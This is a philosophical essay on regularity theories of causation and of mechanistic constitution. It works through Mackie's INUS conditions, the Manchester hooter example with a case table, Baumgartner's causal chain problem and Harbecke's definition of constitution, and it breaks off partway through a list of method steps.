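# Spurious regularities and inert parts as counterexamples to the regularity theory of constitution

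## What a regularity theory says about causes and about parts

A regularity theory accounts for a relation between two things by a pattern in when they occur. The best-known regularity theories concern causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes the view philosophers usually credit to David Hume, on which one event causes another if it comes first, the two are next to each other in space and time, and events like the second always follow events like the first. On this view, there is nothing more to causation, and no hidden power by which the cause forces its effect to happen.

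Around 2010 philosophers of science began to apply the same idea to the relation between what a system does and the parts that do it. A brain or an engine has many parts, but only some of them belong to the mechanism behind a given thing the system does (the *phenomenon*). These parts are the phenomenon's *constituents*. A regularity theory of constitution identifies them by patterns of presence and absence, much as Hume identified causes.

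Regularity theories of causation have long faced the problem that two things can always occur together without either causing the other. A rooster may crow before every sunrise, but it doesn't make the sun rise. If regularities can mislead about causes, they can presumably mislead about parts too. For example, a brain region might become active every time a person remembers a face, yet contribute nothing to the remembering. Whether a regularity theory can exclude such a region depends on the exact wording of its definitions.

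### Sufficient conditions and their idle members

A *factor* is a type of event or activity, such as striking a match, that is either present or absent in a given situation. The factors that an analysis takes into account make up its *factor frame*. One factor is *sufficient* for another if the second is present in every situation where the first is, and *necessary* for it if the second never occurs without the first. In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk read both as plain if-then statements, so "A is sufficient for B" means only that no situation has A and lacks B.

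Sufficiency in this sense is too weak to define causes. Striking a dry match in oxygen is sufficient for fire, setting aside wind and the like, but so is striking a dry match in oxygen while singing. Adding a member to a sufficient condition only narrows the situations in which the whole condition holds, so it can't create a situation in which the condition holds and the outcome doesn't occur. If every member of a sufficient condition were a cause, singing would cause fires, and so would anything else added to the condition.

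The remedy is to test each member of the condition in turn and discard it if the remaining members still guarantee the outcome. Baumgartner and Falk trace this principle to Broad (1930), in *The Principles of Demonstrative Induction (I.)*. The singing can be discarded because a fire still follows every time without it. The striking has to stay, since there are unstruck dry matches in oxygen that do not burn. The members left when no more can be discarded form a *minimally sufficient condition*.

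J. L. Mackie built the best-known modern regularity theory on this idea. Mackie (1965), *Causes and Conditions*, uses the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the fire. It was not sufficient alone, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right spot. Neither the short circuit nor the set was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burnt the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. More formally, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the example, X is the presence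 of inflammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways the house might have caught fire.

The "or Y" is needed because most outcomes can come about in several ways, so a full regularity is a list of alternatives. Baumgartner and Falk imagine a city whose only sources of power are a wind farm and a nuclear plant. The city has electricity if and only if the wind farm is in operation and the wind blows, or the nuclear plant is in operation. Each alternative is minimally sufficient. Neither is necessary on its own, but the list as a whole is. The list also contains nothing superfluous, since without the nuclear plant it would not cover windless days when the city still has electricity. Such a list is a *minimally necessary disjunction*. A minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions, all for one outcome, is a *minimal theory* of that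 outcome.

In 2001, Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May added a requirement that Mackie had not made, that the list itself contain no superfluous entries. They did so to handle cases like the factory hooters in Manchester that seem to send workers home in London. Regularity theorists have since continued in this direction. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, characterises the whole family of theories as Mackie's account plus further constraints against redundancy.

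### From causes to constituents

A cause and its effect are two separate events, and the effect typically comes later, as when flipping a switch causes the lights to come on. Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, contrasts this with how the parts of a mechanism relate to a capacity, such as the eye's capacity to discriminate colours. Light passes through the pupil and reaches the rods and cones of the retina, where it changes the shape of pigment molecules, and the receptor cells then send a signal out through the optic nerve. Within the eye, this process is colour discrimination, rather than the cause of a later event. The capacity exists at the same time as the mechanism, and Couch argues that the mechanism guarantees the capacity in a stronger sense than any cause guarantees its effect.

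Baumgartner and Falk distinguish causation from constitution by requiring the factors in a causal regularity to be "modally independent", which rules out factors related by logic, meaning or constitution. A regularity theory of constitution has to lift that restriction, since constitution is the relation it is meant to capture. It keeps the minimal conditions but replaces the independence requirement with one about parts and wholes.

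Jens Harbecke has defended the most exact version since 2010 and restates it in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference* (2018). Let φ be a type of activity in some part, such as the firing of a certain kind of cell, and let ψ be the phenomenon. Then φ constitutes ψ if and only if three clauses hold.

- (i) φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition of ψ. Call this condition φX₁, where X₁ stands for whatever else is needed.
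- (ii) φX₁ is one entry in a list "φX₁ or X₂ or … or Xₙ". Every entry is minimally sufficient for ψ, and the list as a whole is minimally necessary for ψ.
- (iii) Whenever φ and X₁ occur together, their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and that instance of ψ is in turn part of the region that φ and X₁ fill between them.

Clause (i) restates Broad's principle. Cells and hormones that are jointly sufficient for the phenomenon qualify only if removing any one of them would leave the rest insufficient. Clause (ii) allows for other mechanisms of the same phenomenon, which matters in biology because two animals may perform the same task with different tissue. It also removes redundant alternatives from the list. Both clauses could belong to a theory of causation, but clause (iii) makes the definition one of constitution. Harbecke treats instances of activities as regions of space and time,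 and the clause requires the complete mechanism and the phenomenon to occupy the same region. A light switch in the hall fails this requirement for the lamp in the bedroom, however regular the connection.

Harbecke's own illustration is group conformity, the tendency to follow a majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after other participants had given a plainly wrong answer, and many went along with it. Harbecke draws on later brain research to assemble a chain of mechanisms at several levels. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signalling molecule in the brain, is active in the circuits that link the cortex with the amygdala, which is central to emotion. This activity partly constitutes a specific activation of the amygdala. That activation partly constitutes the activation of a wider network for empathy, which in turn constitutes,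 partly or wholly, the tendency to conform. All the links have the same form. For example, oxytocin activity, together with certain other conditions that nobody has yet specified, is minimally sufficient for the amygdala activation and occurs in the same place at the same time.

To show how one could find out that a link of this kind holds, Harbecke points to a 2007 experiment by Domes and colleagues, in which one group of subjects received oxytocin through the nose and another a placebo, forty-five minutes before a brain scan. He reduces the outcome to a schematic table with two columns, in which the relevant activation is present with oxytocin and absent without it. He can then infer that oxytocin is not redundant, because the conditions that the two groups share do not guarantee the activation without it. The inference holds only if the groups are alike in all other relevant respects,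 an assumption that Harbecke calls homogeneity and compares to the one behind Mill's method of difference. If some other factor varied with the oxytocin, the table would look the same and would be equally good evidence for that factor.

The definition is deterministic. Harbecke defends this on the grounds that cognitive scientists assume a cognitive phenomenon cannot occur without its neural mechanism and inevitably occurs once the mechanism is in place. Apart from the notion of parthood, the definition is also extensional, meaning that it depends only on which types occur together in which situations. Harbecke counts this as the beauty of the approach, but it also limits how the definition can exclude idle parts. None of the three clauses contains a term such as "contributes" or "does work", so the definition can keep an idle part out of the mechanism only if idle and working parts differ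 in what they occur with or where they occur.

Couch's version is simpler. He adopts Mackie's formula almost word for word, defining a relevant part as an *inus component*: an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is unnecessary but sufficient for the capacity it realises. In his example, a structure has four parts, A, B, C and D, but only A, B and C are needed for some capacity F. A, B and C are therefore inus components, and D is "an irrelevant part that should be ignored". In an eye, D might be the waste products floating inside it. For Couch, relevance is always relative to a particular capacity. The lens is relevant to focusing, but not to taking up information from light, because it only adjusts that information.

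Couch's account has no counterpart to the pruning of the list in Harbecke's clause (ii). It also has no separate clause about overlap in space and time, and relies instead on the idea that a mechanism *realises* a capacity, a relation Couch assumes is non-causal. The most noticeable difference in practice is that Harbecke defines constitution for types of activity in general, whereas Couch asks what was needed on a particular occasion. If a person has two healthy kidneys, and the second could take over if the first failed, then the first doesn't look necessary for filtering the blood. Couch replies that it was necessary for the filtering on that occasion, as it actually took place. On Harbecke's definition, it is more natural to treat the second kidney's takeover as another entry in the list of alternatives.

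### Parts that come along without working

Couch's part D is an easy case because he stipulates that it has no role. But researchers might find a part inside the system that is active whenever the phenomenon occurs, and not know that it has no role. What in the clauses excludes that part?

Clause (iii) is of little use, since the part lies inside the system and its activity coincides with the phenomenon. Drawing the phenomenon's region tightly enough to include only the working parts would require already knowing which parts those are. The match example shows how the remaining two clauses, which concern redundancy, can run into difficulty. If a man sings whenever he strikes a match and never at any other time, then for the matches in his hands, singing in the presence of a dry match and oxygen is sufficient for fire. This condition is even minimally sufficient, since no member can be dropped: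 without the singing there is no striking either. So there are two candidate conditions, one that includes the striking and one that includes the singing. A minimally necessary list can't keep both, since each makes the other superfluous, but the pattern doesn't determine which to remove.

Some idle parts differ from the singing. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, uses the term *sterile effect* for a part that a constituent changes but that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. When a heart valve snaps shut, for example, the tissue around it vibrates. A doctor can hear the vibration through a stethoscope, but it pumps no blood. Because the vibration depends on the valve, it occurs regularly with the valve's closing and so with the pumping. An *isolated part* sits inside the system but is causally detached from the working mechanism, as Couch's floating waste products more or less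 are, so nothing makes it follow the phenomenon. If the waste is present on some occasions and missing on others while the eye discriminates colours equally well, it is redundant in the way that ordinary singing is, and clause (i) removes it. The clause would also remove waste that is always present, because the receptors and the other working parts are sufficient without it. Sterile effects look like the harder problem for a regularity theory, since they can be as regular as the constituents that produce them.

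Craver's account, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, identifies constituents by experiment. A part is a constituent if changing the part changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does changes the part, a test known as *mutual manipulability*. The pupil passes because eye drops that stop it from working disturb the eye's control of brightness, and blocking the light that enters the eye alters the pupil. Couch objects that such a test provides evidence of relevance but does not define relevance. Harbecke's clauses do not mention such changes from outside (*interventions*). Under these clauses, an intervention matters only through the new combinations of factors it produces, such as a heart that pumps while something damps the vibration.

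Such combinations are easiest to produce in artificial neural networks, where researchers can change any single part at will, as they cannot in a human brain. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from earlier units, weighs and combines them, and passes a number on. A *component* is any piece of the network that researchers single out for study, such as one unit (a "neuron") or, in a language model, an *attention head*, which carries information from one position in a text to another. A component's *activity* on a given input is the number or list of numbers it produces when the network processes that input. *Ablation* means switching a component off, or replacing its activity with an uninformative value such as its average over many inputs, to see whether the network's output suffers. In *activation patching*, researchers record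 a component's activity on one input and insert it while the network processes a different input. If the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced, the component's activity makes a difference to it. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe it as a sub-network that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. One of their examples is how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Certain attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others retrieve the letter that came after it. A component is *inert* with respect to an output if its activity makes no difference to that output. An inert component may still be active every time the output appears, just as the tissue around a heart valve vibrates with every beat.

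## Factory hooters in Manchester and workers in London

A factory hooter is a loud horn or steam whistle that marks the beginning and end of working hours. Philosophers have used it as an example in debates about causation since at least 1921, when Russell argued in *The Analysis of Mind* that regularity does not pick out one antecedent as "the" cause. In his example, men leave a factory for dinner when its hooter sounds at twelve o'clock, but they leave just as regularly after the innumerable hooters that sound at twelve in other factories. In his view, no known antecedent is quite invariable, and many are nearly so.

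In the best-known version, from Mackie's 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*, hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London then stop work. The Londoners cannot hear the hooters, and they would leave at five even if every hooter in Manchester were broken. Both events depend on the time of day, and neither contributes to the other.

According to Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, the example led Mackie to abandon his attempt to analyse causation by regularities alone. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Lewisian regularity theory*, likewise describe him as giving up on a reductive theory, one that explains causation entirely in non-causal terms. Later regularity theorists think he gave up too early, and their argument depends on the details of the example.

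### How the hooter passes Mackie's test

At first sight the hooter seems easy to exclude. It can sound at other times, for instance during a fire drill, and the Londoners stay at work when it does. So the hooter isn't sufficient for their leaving. The difficulty appears once the analysis allows for such exceptions. Baumgartner shows this with a simple structure in which two effects share a cause and each also has a cause of its own. Applied to the hooters, it has five factors:

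- C: it is five o'clock.
- A: the Manchester hooter sounds.
- D: something else sets off the hooter, say a fire drill in Manchester.
- B: the London workers leave.
- E: something else makes the workers leave, say a power cut in London.

Suppose that these are the only causes and that each is enough by itself. Then A occurs if and only if C or D does, and B occurs if and only if C or E does. The time, the drill and the power cut are independent, so they can combine in eight ways, and each combination determines whether the hooter sounds and whether the workers leave. In the table, 1 means a factor is present and 0 means it is absent.

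| Case | C (five o'clock) | D (drill) | E (power cut) | A (hooter) | B (workers leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition "A without D", meaning that the hooter sounds and there is no drill, holds in cases 3 and 4. The Londoners leave in both, so the condition is sufficient for B. The hooter never sounds without a cause, so if it sounds and there is no drill, it must be five o'clock, and at five the Londoners leave. This reasoning goes from one effect, the hooter, back to the common cause, and then forward to the other effect, the Londoners' leaving. Sufficiency allows both steps because, read as a plain if-then statement, it ignores the direction of causation.

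The condition is also minimally sufficient. If we drop "without D", the hooter alone is not sufficient, because in case 6 it sounds while the Londoners stay at work. If we drop the hooter, the absence of a drill is not sufficient, because in case 8 there is no drill and nobody leaves. So neither member is redundant, unlike the singing when someone sings while striking a match.

Five o'clock and the power cut are also each minimally sufficient for B. If we leave aside combinations that never occur, such as a drill without a hooter, B has no other minimally sufficient conditions. The disjunction "A without D, or C, or E" is both necessary and sufficient for the workers' leaving. The Manchester hooter is therefore an INUS condition of their leaving, where Mackie's X is the absence of a drill and his Y is five o'clock or the power cut. By Mackie's definition, then, the Manchester hooter helps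 cause the London workers to leave.

### Striking out the superfluous alternative

Graßhoff and May's repair, as Baumgartner presents it, removes any entry that the list doesn't need in order to cover every case in which the outcome occurs. The workers leave in cases 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The power cut (E) has to stay, because in cases 5 and 7 it isn't five o'clock and "A without D" doesn't hold. "A without D" can be removed, because it is five o'clock (C) in every case that entry covers. The minimal theory of the workers' leaving is therefore "C or E", which covers all six cases, needs both entries and doesn't include the hooter.

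We strike out "A without D" rather than C only because of case 2, where it is five o'clock, there is a drill in Manchester, and there is no power cut in London. The workers leave, and only C (its being five o'clock) can account for this, since there is no power cut and the drill rules out "A without D". In every other case where it is five o'clock, either there is a power cut or the hooter sounds without a drill, so C would be redundant if it were not for case 2.

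Without case 2, the repair would fail. "A without D" would still be minimally sufficient, since that depends only on cases 6 and 8, where nobody leaves. But there would be two minimal lists, "C or E" and "A without D, or E", and the definition would give no reason to prefer the first. The definition therefore excludes the hooter only if a drill has at some time coincided with five o'clock on a day without a power cut.

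Baumgartner and Falk count a combination of factors as possible only if it exists at some time, past, present or future, in the actual world. They therefore cannot appeal to a fire drill that could have taken place at five but never does. If Manchester's fire officers always avoid five o'clock, the five factors alone do not settle whether the hooter is a cause. This is uncomfortable for a theory of causation, because nobody would think that the timetable of fire drills in Manchester matters to what makes Londoners go home.

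A defender can reply that five factors are too few. If the hooter is broken at five and there is no power cut, for example, the Londoners leave although no hooter has sounded. "C or E" covers that case, but "A without D, or E" does not. So a richer set of factors can provide the separation that the fire drills did not. This reply works well for hooters, which can fail in many ways, but it helps less with a by-product that nothing ever separates from its cause.

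### Surviving every enlargement of the factor frame

Another weakness of the pruning is that it can remove the hooter only if five o'clock is on the list to take its place, and researchers don't always know the common cause at the start.

Baumgartner imagines scientists who have not yet thought of C. They find that "A without D" and E are each minimally sufficient for B. They also find cases like case 2, where B occurs although neither condition holds, so they add a placeholder for unidentified causes. Their provisional theory is "A without D, or E, or something unknown". It includes the hooter, and nothing in their factor frame gives them a reason to remove it. When they later discover C and add it to the theory, "A without D" becomes superfluous, so they can remove the hooter.

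Baumgartner therefore counts a factor as directly causally relevant to an outcome only if it is part of a minimal theory of that outcome and remains part of one however many further factors the analysis includes. The hooter fails this requirement because adding five o'clock to the analysis makes it superfluous, while five o'clock meets the requirement because no added factor would make it superfluous. Harbecke's definition of constitution includes Graßhoff and May's pruning, but the three clauses stated above do not include this requirement.

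Andreas and Günther retell the example without the placeholder and say that, as long as C is left out, B occurs if and only if "A without D" or E does. Without the placeholder, this is false in case 2. In both case 2 and case 6, the hooter sounds, there is a drill, and there is no power cut, so the two cases look the same to someone who ignores the time. But the workers leave in case 2 and stay in case 6. The regularity would hold without exception only if case 2 never occurred. In Baumgartner and Falk's newer theory, which uses no placeholders, scientists whose frame leaves out C would have no complete regularity for B, so they would not arrive at a false one.

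A condition may be spurious if two of its members can never be absent together. Baumgartner mentions this sign, which May noticed in 1999 and which can be spotted before the common cause is found. Both members of "A without D" would be absent only if there were a drill while the hooter stayed silent, but a drill always sets off the hooter. The members of an ordinary complex cause are not tied together in this way, since a match can be both wet and unstruck. When two members are tied together, one of them may be included only because it indicates something about the causes of the other.

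The requirement covers every possible enlargement, so no finite investigation can show that a factor meets it. This does not count against it as a definition of causation, because a definition need not also be a test. Baumgartner and Falk argue that a factor is better supported if it has survived a long series of enlargements than if it has survived only a few, and they think causal inference in science normally works this way. The requirement is harder to defend if there are by-products that no enlargement would remove.

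### The causal chain problem

Baumgartner (2007), in *Complex Causal Structures*, found a large class of cases in which the combinations of factors do not distinguish a cause from a by-product. These cases arise because pruning a list of conditions tends to keep only the last link in a causal chain before the outcome. Suppose the clock in a London factory sets off the factory's own hooter, and the workers leave when they hear it. Here the hooter is a genuine cause of their leaving. Once it is on the list of conditions, the clock is superfluous, because the hooter sounds whenever the clock reaches five. To count the clock as a cause, Baumgartner treats it as an indirect one, connected to the workers' leaving by a sequence of direct causes.

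The trouble is that one can usually prune in the other direction too. Take five factors again, with the letters used afresh. Here are two structures:

- The chain: B occurs if and only if A or D does, and C occurs if and only if B or E does.
- The common cause: B occurs if and only if A or D does, and C occurs if and only if A or D or E does.

In the chain, A and D each lead to B, and B leads to C. In the common cause structure, A and D each produce both B and C, and B has no effect on C. Yet the two structures permit the same combinations. A, D and E can be present or absent in eight ways. In the six where A or D is present, B and C are both present in both structures. In the other two, B is absent and C is present only if E is. The combinations match because the first half of each description makes B equivalent to "A or D", so either expression can replace the other in the second half.

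Baumgartner illustrates the chain with a car that one can start by turning the key (A) or by short-circuiting the ignition cable (D). Either makes the engine run (B), and the car moves (C) if the engine runs or if someone pushes or tows it (E). He illustrates the common cause with a city where two power stations (A and D) each supply electricity to the same two houses. B is electricity in the first house, and C is electricity in the second, which also has a generator (E). A list of which factors occurred together would be identical for the car and the city, even though the running engine clearly moves the car and electricity in the first house clearly does nothing for the second.

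The problem is general, because Baumgartner gives a procedure that turns a chain of any length into a common cause structure with the same combinations. But not every common cause structure can be turned into a chain this way. The combinations rule out a chain if each of two joint effects has a cause that it does not share with the other, as in the original hooter example, where the drill affects only the hooter and the power cut affects only the Londoners.

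A small change to the story removes this protection. Suppose that the Manchester hooter sounds only at five on weekdays and at noon on Saturdays, and that the Londoners leave at those times and also during power cuts. Five o'clock and Saturday noon now correspond to the two power stations, and the hooter to the first house. The combinations fit a chain in which the time sets off the hooter and the hooter sends the Londoners home. Graßhoff and May's pruning can't rule out this chain, because "the hooter sounds or there is a power cut" is now as good a minimal list as the true one.

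This version of the example is more worrying for parts of mechanisms. A sterile effect that changes when, and only when, a working part changes is in the same position as a hooter that is never used for fire drills.

Baumgartner solves this by enlarging the factor frame again. In the car example, one might add starting the engine with jump leads. Anything that gets the engine running also gets the car moving, so B and C still occur together. In the city example, one might add a generator in the first house. It can supply that house while the second is dark, so B and C no longer always occur together. Baumgartner bases a rule on this difference. B is a cause of C if every part of a minimally sufficient condition of B is also part of a minimally sufficient condition of C, and no enlargement of the frame changes this. Researchers should assume a causal chain until they find a factor that brings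 about one without the other.

The generator in the first house takes the place of an experiment, because it changes B by a route that bypasses A and D and shows that C doesn't follow.

The rule is weakest where no separating factor exists. Baumgartner concedes that there might be a common cause structure whose two joint effects remain tied together whatever factors one adds. The data would then never show that the chain is wrong. He prefers the chain because it explains why the tie persists, whereas the common cause structure merely permits it, and because the chain needs fewer causal links. These are sensible grounds for choosing a hypothesis. But the theory can exclude only by-products that something could at some time separate from the working cause, so if B really is a by-product that nothing ever separates, the rule counts it as a cause.

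### Time, distance and energy

The obvious response is that some further fact must distinguish the two structures, since we know that one house doesn't power another. Baumgartner considers several candidates for this fact and rejects them all.

One proposal is to use time order to tell a chain from a common cause structure. In a chain, B comes before C, while the joint effects of a common cause can occur simultaneously, though they don't have to. If the wires to the first house are shorter, the electricity always arrives there first, even though the first house does nothing for the second. Time order would also be misleading about the hooters if they sounded a second before the Londoners put down their tools. At most, then, it identifies those common cause structures whose effects occur together, and even this assumes that a cause can never be simultaneous with its effect. Baumgartner challenges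 that assumption with Kant's example of a lead ball that makes a hollow in the cushion it rests on. He also avoids time order because some philosophers hope to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation. That reason matters only to people who share the hope, but the electricity example is enough to defeat the proposal without it.

Requiring a direct cause to be next to its effect gives the right answer about the hooters, but only because Manchester is a long way from London. In Russell's version, the irrelevant hooter could be across the street. Baumgartner tests the requirement on the car, stipulating that "next to" means within two seconds and fifty centimetres. In an ordinary car, the key is close to the ignition system and further from the wheels. If an eccentric engineer put the starter lock on the hubcap of a rear wheel and wired it to the spark plug as usual, the key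 would be right beside the wheels, but turning it would still move the car only by way of the engine. Similarly, the two houses could be next door to each other without the electricity in one causing the electricity in the other.

One could refine the idea by requiring an unbroken series of neighbouring events between cause and effect. But then one would need a very detailed description of every process before saying anything about its causes, and it is hard to see what the series would consist of when a firm's budget deficit leads it to lay off staff. The hubcap car is also a problem, because the lock touches the wheel. To dismiss this as the wrong sort of contact, one has to say that no causal influence passes through it, but a theory meant to define causation can't presuppose the notion of causal influence.

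The transfer of energy is a better criterion. Energy passes from the engine to the wheels and none passes from one house to the other, and moving the lock to the hubcap changes neither fact. The criterion would also rule out the Manchester hooter as a cause, since no energy from it makes the Londoners leave. Baumgartner has three replies. First, many causes transfer no energy to their effects. Someone who turns off the kitchen light can cause another person to stumble over a bottle, and it would be odd to look for energy that passed from the causes of the French Revolution to the fall of the Bastille. Second, he suspects that one cannot say what a transfer is without already knowing what a causal process is. Third, if a device were installed between B and C to detect the transfer, the device and the energy it measures would be two more factors, and the enlarged chain would have its own common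 cause counterpart that fits all the same combinations.

The stumble in the dark is the stronger reply, because it shows that energy transfer can't be a requirement for causation in general. The argument about the detector shows only that transfer can't be inferred from a list of what occurs with what. Someone who regards transfer as a physical fact beyond such lists could accept this and still use transfer to tell cars from houses, but would no longer hold a regularity theory.

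Baumgartner also considers a more formal restriction. The derivation that links chains to common causes assumes that if A is suitably close to B, and B to C, then A is suitably close to C. One could block the derivation by requiring a relation for which this inference doesn't always hold. But we can know that the inference sometimes fails without knowing which events stand in the relation, so the restriction alone doesn't decide any particular case.

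### Two current regularity theories

Recent work has gone in two directions. Baumgartner and Falk still aim for a fully reductive theory and look for redundancies that earlier versions missed. Andreas and Günther give up that aim, at least for now, and build the direction of causation into the laws they start from.

Baumgartner and Falk found that whole regularities can be redundant. They return to the city that gets its power from a wind farm and a nuclear plant, and add an alarm that goes off whenever either is out of operation. The electricity and the alarm have the minimal theories one would expect. But a third regularity also holds, namely that the nuclear plant is in operation if and only if the city has power while the wind farm is out of operation, or the alarm is silent. Neither of these two alternative conditions can be removed, nor can any part of them. By the older definitions,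 the alarm's silence would therefore be a cause of the nuclear plant's operating.

Baumgartner and Falk remove the third regularity by applying the redundancy test a third time, now to the whole set of regularities. The first two regularities already permit exactly the combinations that occur, so the third rules out nothing further. Neither of the first two can be removed in this way. When Baumgartner and Falk drew causal structures at random by computer, about 35 per cent of the draws produced a backward regularity of this sort. The original hooter example contains none, because during a drill and a power cut the hooter sounds and the Londoners leave whether or not it is five o'clock (cases 1 and 5), so the time can't be inferred from the other factors.

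In the new theory, a factor is causally relevant to an outcome if it belongs to a regularity that passes all these tests and still passes them under every suitable enlargement. This slightly changes the treatment of chains. If the connection between the engine and the moving car holds under all enlargements, Baumgartner and Falk accept both descriptions of the car, and take one to give the direct causes of its movement and the other the indirect causes. If the connection fails under some enlargement, as it does with the two houses, they accept only the common cause description.

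Baumgartner and Falk's theory relies on the assumption that a complete set of data always corresponds to one determinate causal structure. Some sets of combinations fit several minimal theories that cannot all be true together. For example, "A without B, or B without A, or A without C" holds in exactly the same situations as "A without B, or B without A, or B without C". If an outcome occurs in just these situations, the data don't show whether A or B works together with the absence of C. On Baumgartner and Falk's assumption, further factors would resolve every such ambiguity. They don't argue that the assumption must hold. They say that their theory doesn't apply to worlds where it fails, and that ours isn't one of them. A permanently inseparable by-product would cast doubt on this assumption.

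Andreas and Günther start from a theory that the philosopher David Lewis described and rejected in 1973. On this theory, one event causes another if it is an indispensable member of a set of actual conditions that, together with the laws, entail the second event. The Manchester hooter then counts as a cause of the Londoners' leaving, because one can infer from the hooter that it is five o'clock, and from the time that the Londoners leave. Andreas and Günther's remedy is to allow only inferences from causes to effects.

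Each law has a direction, with an effect on the left and its possible causes on the right. The hooter's possible causes are five o'clock or a drill, and the possible causes of the workers' leaving are five o'clock or a power cut. To find out what follows from an event in the forward direction, one deletes the law with that event on its left and adds the fact that the event occurred. One keeps as many of the other facts as possible as background, as long as the effect doesn't already follow without the event.

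On an ordinary day, there is no drill and no power cut at five o'clock. To test whether the time caused the Londoners to leave, we keep these two absences as background. From these alone it doesn't follow that anyone leaves. If we add that it is five, it follows from the law for the workers that they leave, so the time is a cause. To test the hooter against the same background, we delete the law for the hooter and add the fact that it sounded. Without that law, we can't infer the time from the sound, so nothing follows about the Londoners and the hooter fails the test. If we add to the background that it is five o'clock, the Londoners' leaving follows without the hooter, so the hooter isn't indispensable and still fails.

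The method handles the hooter that has no fire drills just as easily. This is an advantage over the reductive theories, but it depends on what the method assumes. Anyone who writes the law for the workers with the time on the right and no mention of Manchester has already assumed that the hooter isn't a direct cause of their leaving. Andreas and Günther acknowledge that their theory solves the problem only once we have the true laws and know their direction. The theory explains which events are causes, given a correct causal model, but the original objection was that we can't tell from regularities alone which model is correct.

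They turned to this approach because they think Baumgartner's theory faces a dilemma when applied to particular events. Suppose a London factory has an electric hooter and a backup whistle that sounds only if the signal to the hooter fails. On a normal day the signal goes out, the hooter sounds and the workers leave. The whistle was ready but stayed silent, so its readiness did not cause them to leave. Yet without exception, they leave if and only if the signal goes out or the whistle is ready. To see that the whistle was idle, one needs a complete description of the steps in between. But in that description the signal is the only cause of the hooter's sounding, so the two always occur together and one can't tell from regularities which is the cause. Baumgartner needs a second cause of the hooter's sounding to determine the direction, but none can be added to a description that is already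 complete.

How serious this dilemma is depends on whether such complete descriptions ever apply to anything real. Philosophers often stipulate in their examples that an effect has only one possible cause, but a real hooter can also be set off by a short circuit or by someone leaning on the button. If Baumgartner and Falk's assumption holds, complete data would always contain at least two alternative sufficient conditions for every effect, and the dilemma would not arise. Andreas and Günther themselves suggest that a simple model might be an abstraction from a larger one in which every effect has several causes, and they remain optimistic about a reductive theory along those lines.

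Andreas and Günther also object that Baumgartner's theory finds too few causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and is unharmed. In their model, she always ducks when a boulder comes, so she is unharmed in every situation that can occur. An outcome that never varies has only trivial minimally sufficient conditions, such as "she ducks or she doesn't". Baumgartner's theory therefore implies that her ducking doesn't cause her to be unharmed, which seems wrong. Andreas and Günther get the right answer because their method lets them set aside the law by which the boulder makes her duck. Here too a regularity theorist could answer that real hikers sometimes fail to notice boulders, and that a frame with inattentive hikers would include the missing combination of a boulder and a hiker who doesn't duck.

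## A dead end inside a mechanism: Harbecke's own test case

If a by-product of a working part occurs exactly when the part is active, patterns of presence and absence may not show which of the two contributes to what the mechanism does. Harbecke discusses such a case in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, published in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*. His example is a mechanism with a dead-end side branch, and he shows that his method for discovering constituents excludes the branch. But the method relies on experiments, which his definition of constitution doesn't mention, so the definition has to be tested separately.

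### Seven parts of a coffee machine

The example has a phenomenon, G, and seven types of activity inside the system, F1 to F7. F1 and F2 together produce F4, and F3 produces both F5 and F6. F4 and F6 together produce F7. Harbecke assumes these connections are strict, so F4 occurs if and only if F1 and F2 both do, and F5 and F6 each occur if and only if F3 does. In the basic version, all seven are constituents of G, and F5 and F7 together produce some outward behaviour. Researchers can seldom observe a cognitive phenomenon directly, so they have to rely on this behaviour as a sign of G.

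Harbecke leaves the letters abstract, but a coffee machine fits the pattern. Let G be the brewing of coffee, and let the seven factors be as follows:

- F1: the boiler contains water.
- F2: the heating element is on.
- F3: a current flows in the control circuit.
- F4: the boiler contains hot water.
- F5: the outlet valve is open.
- F6: the pump runs.
- F7: hot water passes through the ground coffee.

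When the valve is open and hot water passes through the ground coffee, coffee runs into the cup. This is how someone outside can tell that the machine is brewing.

The parts are hard to test because they act on one another. A full series of difference tests needs every combination of the factors, but hot water doesn't normally pass through the coffee (F7) unless the heating element is on (F2). An experimenter could produce F7 by pouring in boiling water from a kettle. But then coffee would run into the cup whether the heating element was on or off, so the element would look irrelevant.

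### Testing the parts in slices

Harbecke's solution is to test factors together only if none of them is a direct or indirect effect of another. He calls this condition *independent instantiability*. If the factors also belong to a single mechanism, they form a *mechanism slice*, an idea he had already used in *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of factors* (Harbecke 2018). The hot water in the boiler and the running pump form a slice, since neither produces the other. A slice can't contain both the heating element and the flow of hot water through the coffee, because one leads to the other.

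The method starts from the premise that G occurs whenever one of its complete mechanisms does, and never otherwise. It then has four steps:

1. Find all the sets of factors that satisfy independent instantiability.
2. Keep only the *maximal* sets, which means those that would violate the condition if they included any further factor under investigation.
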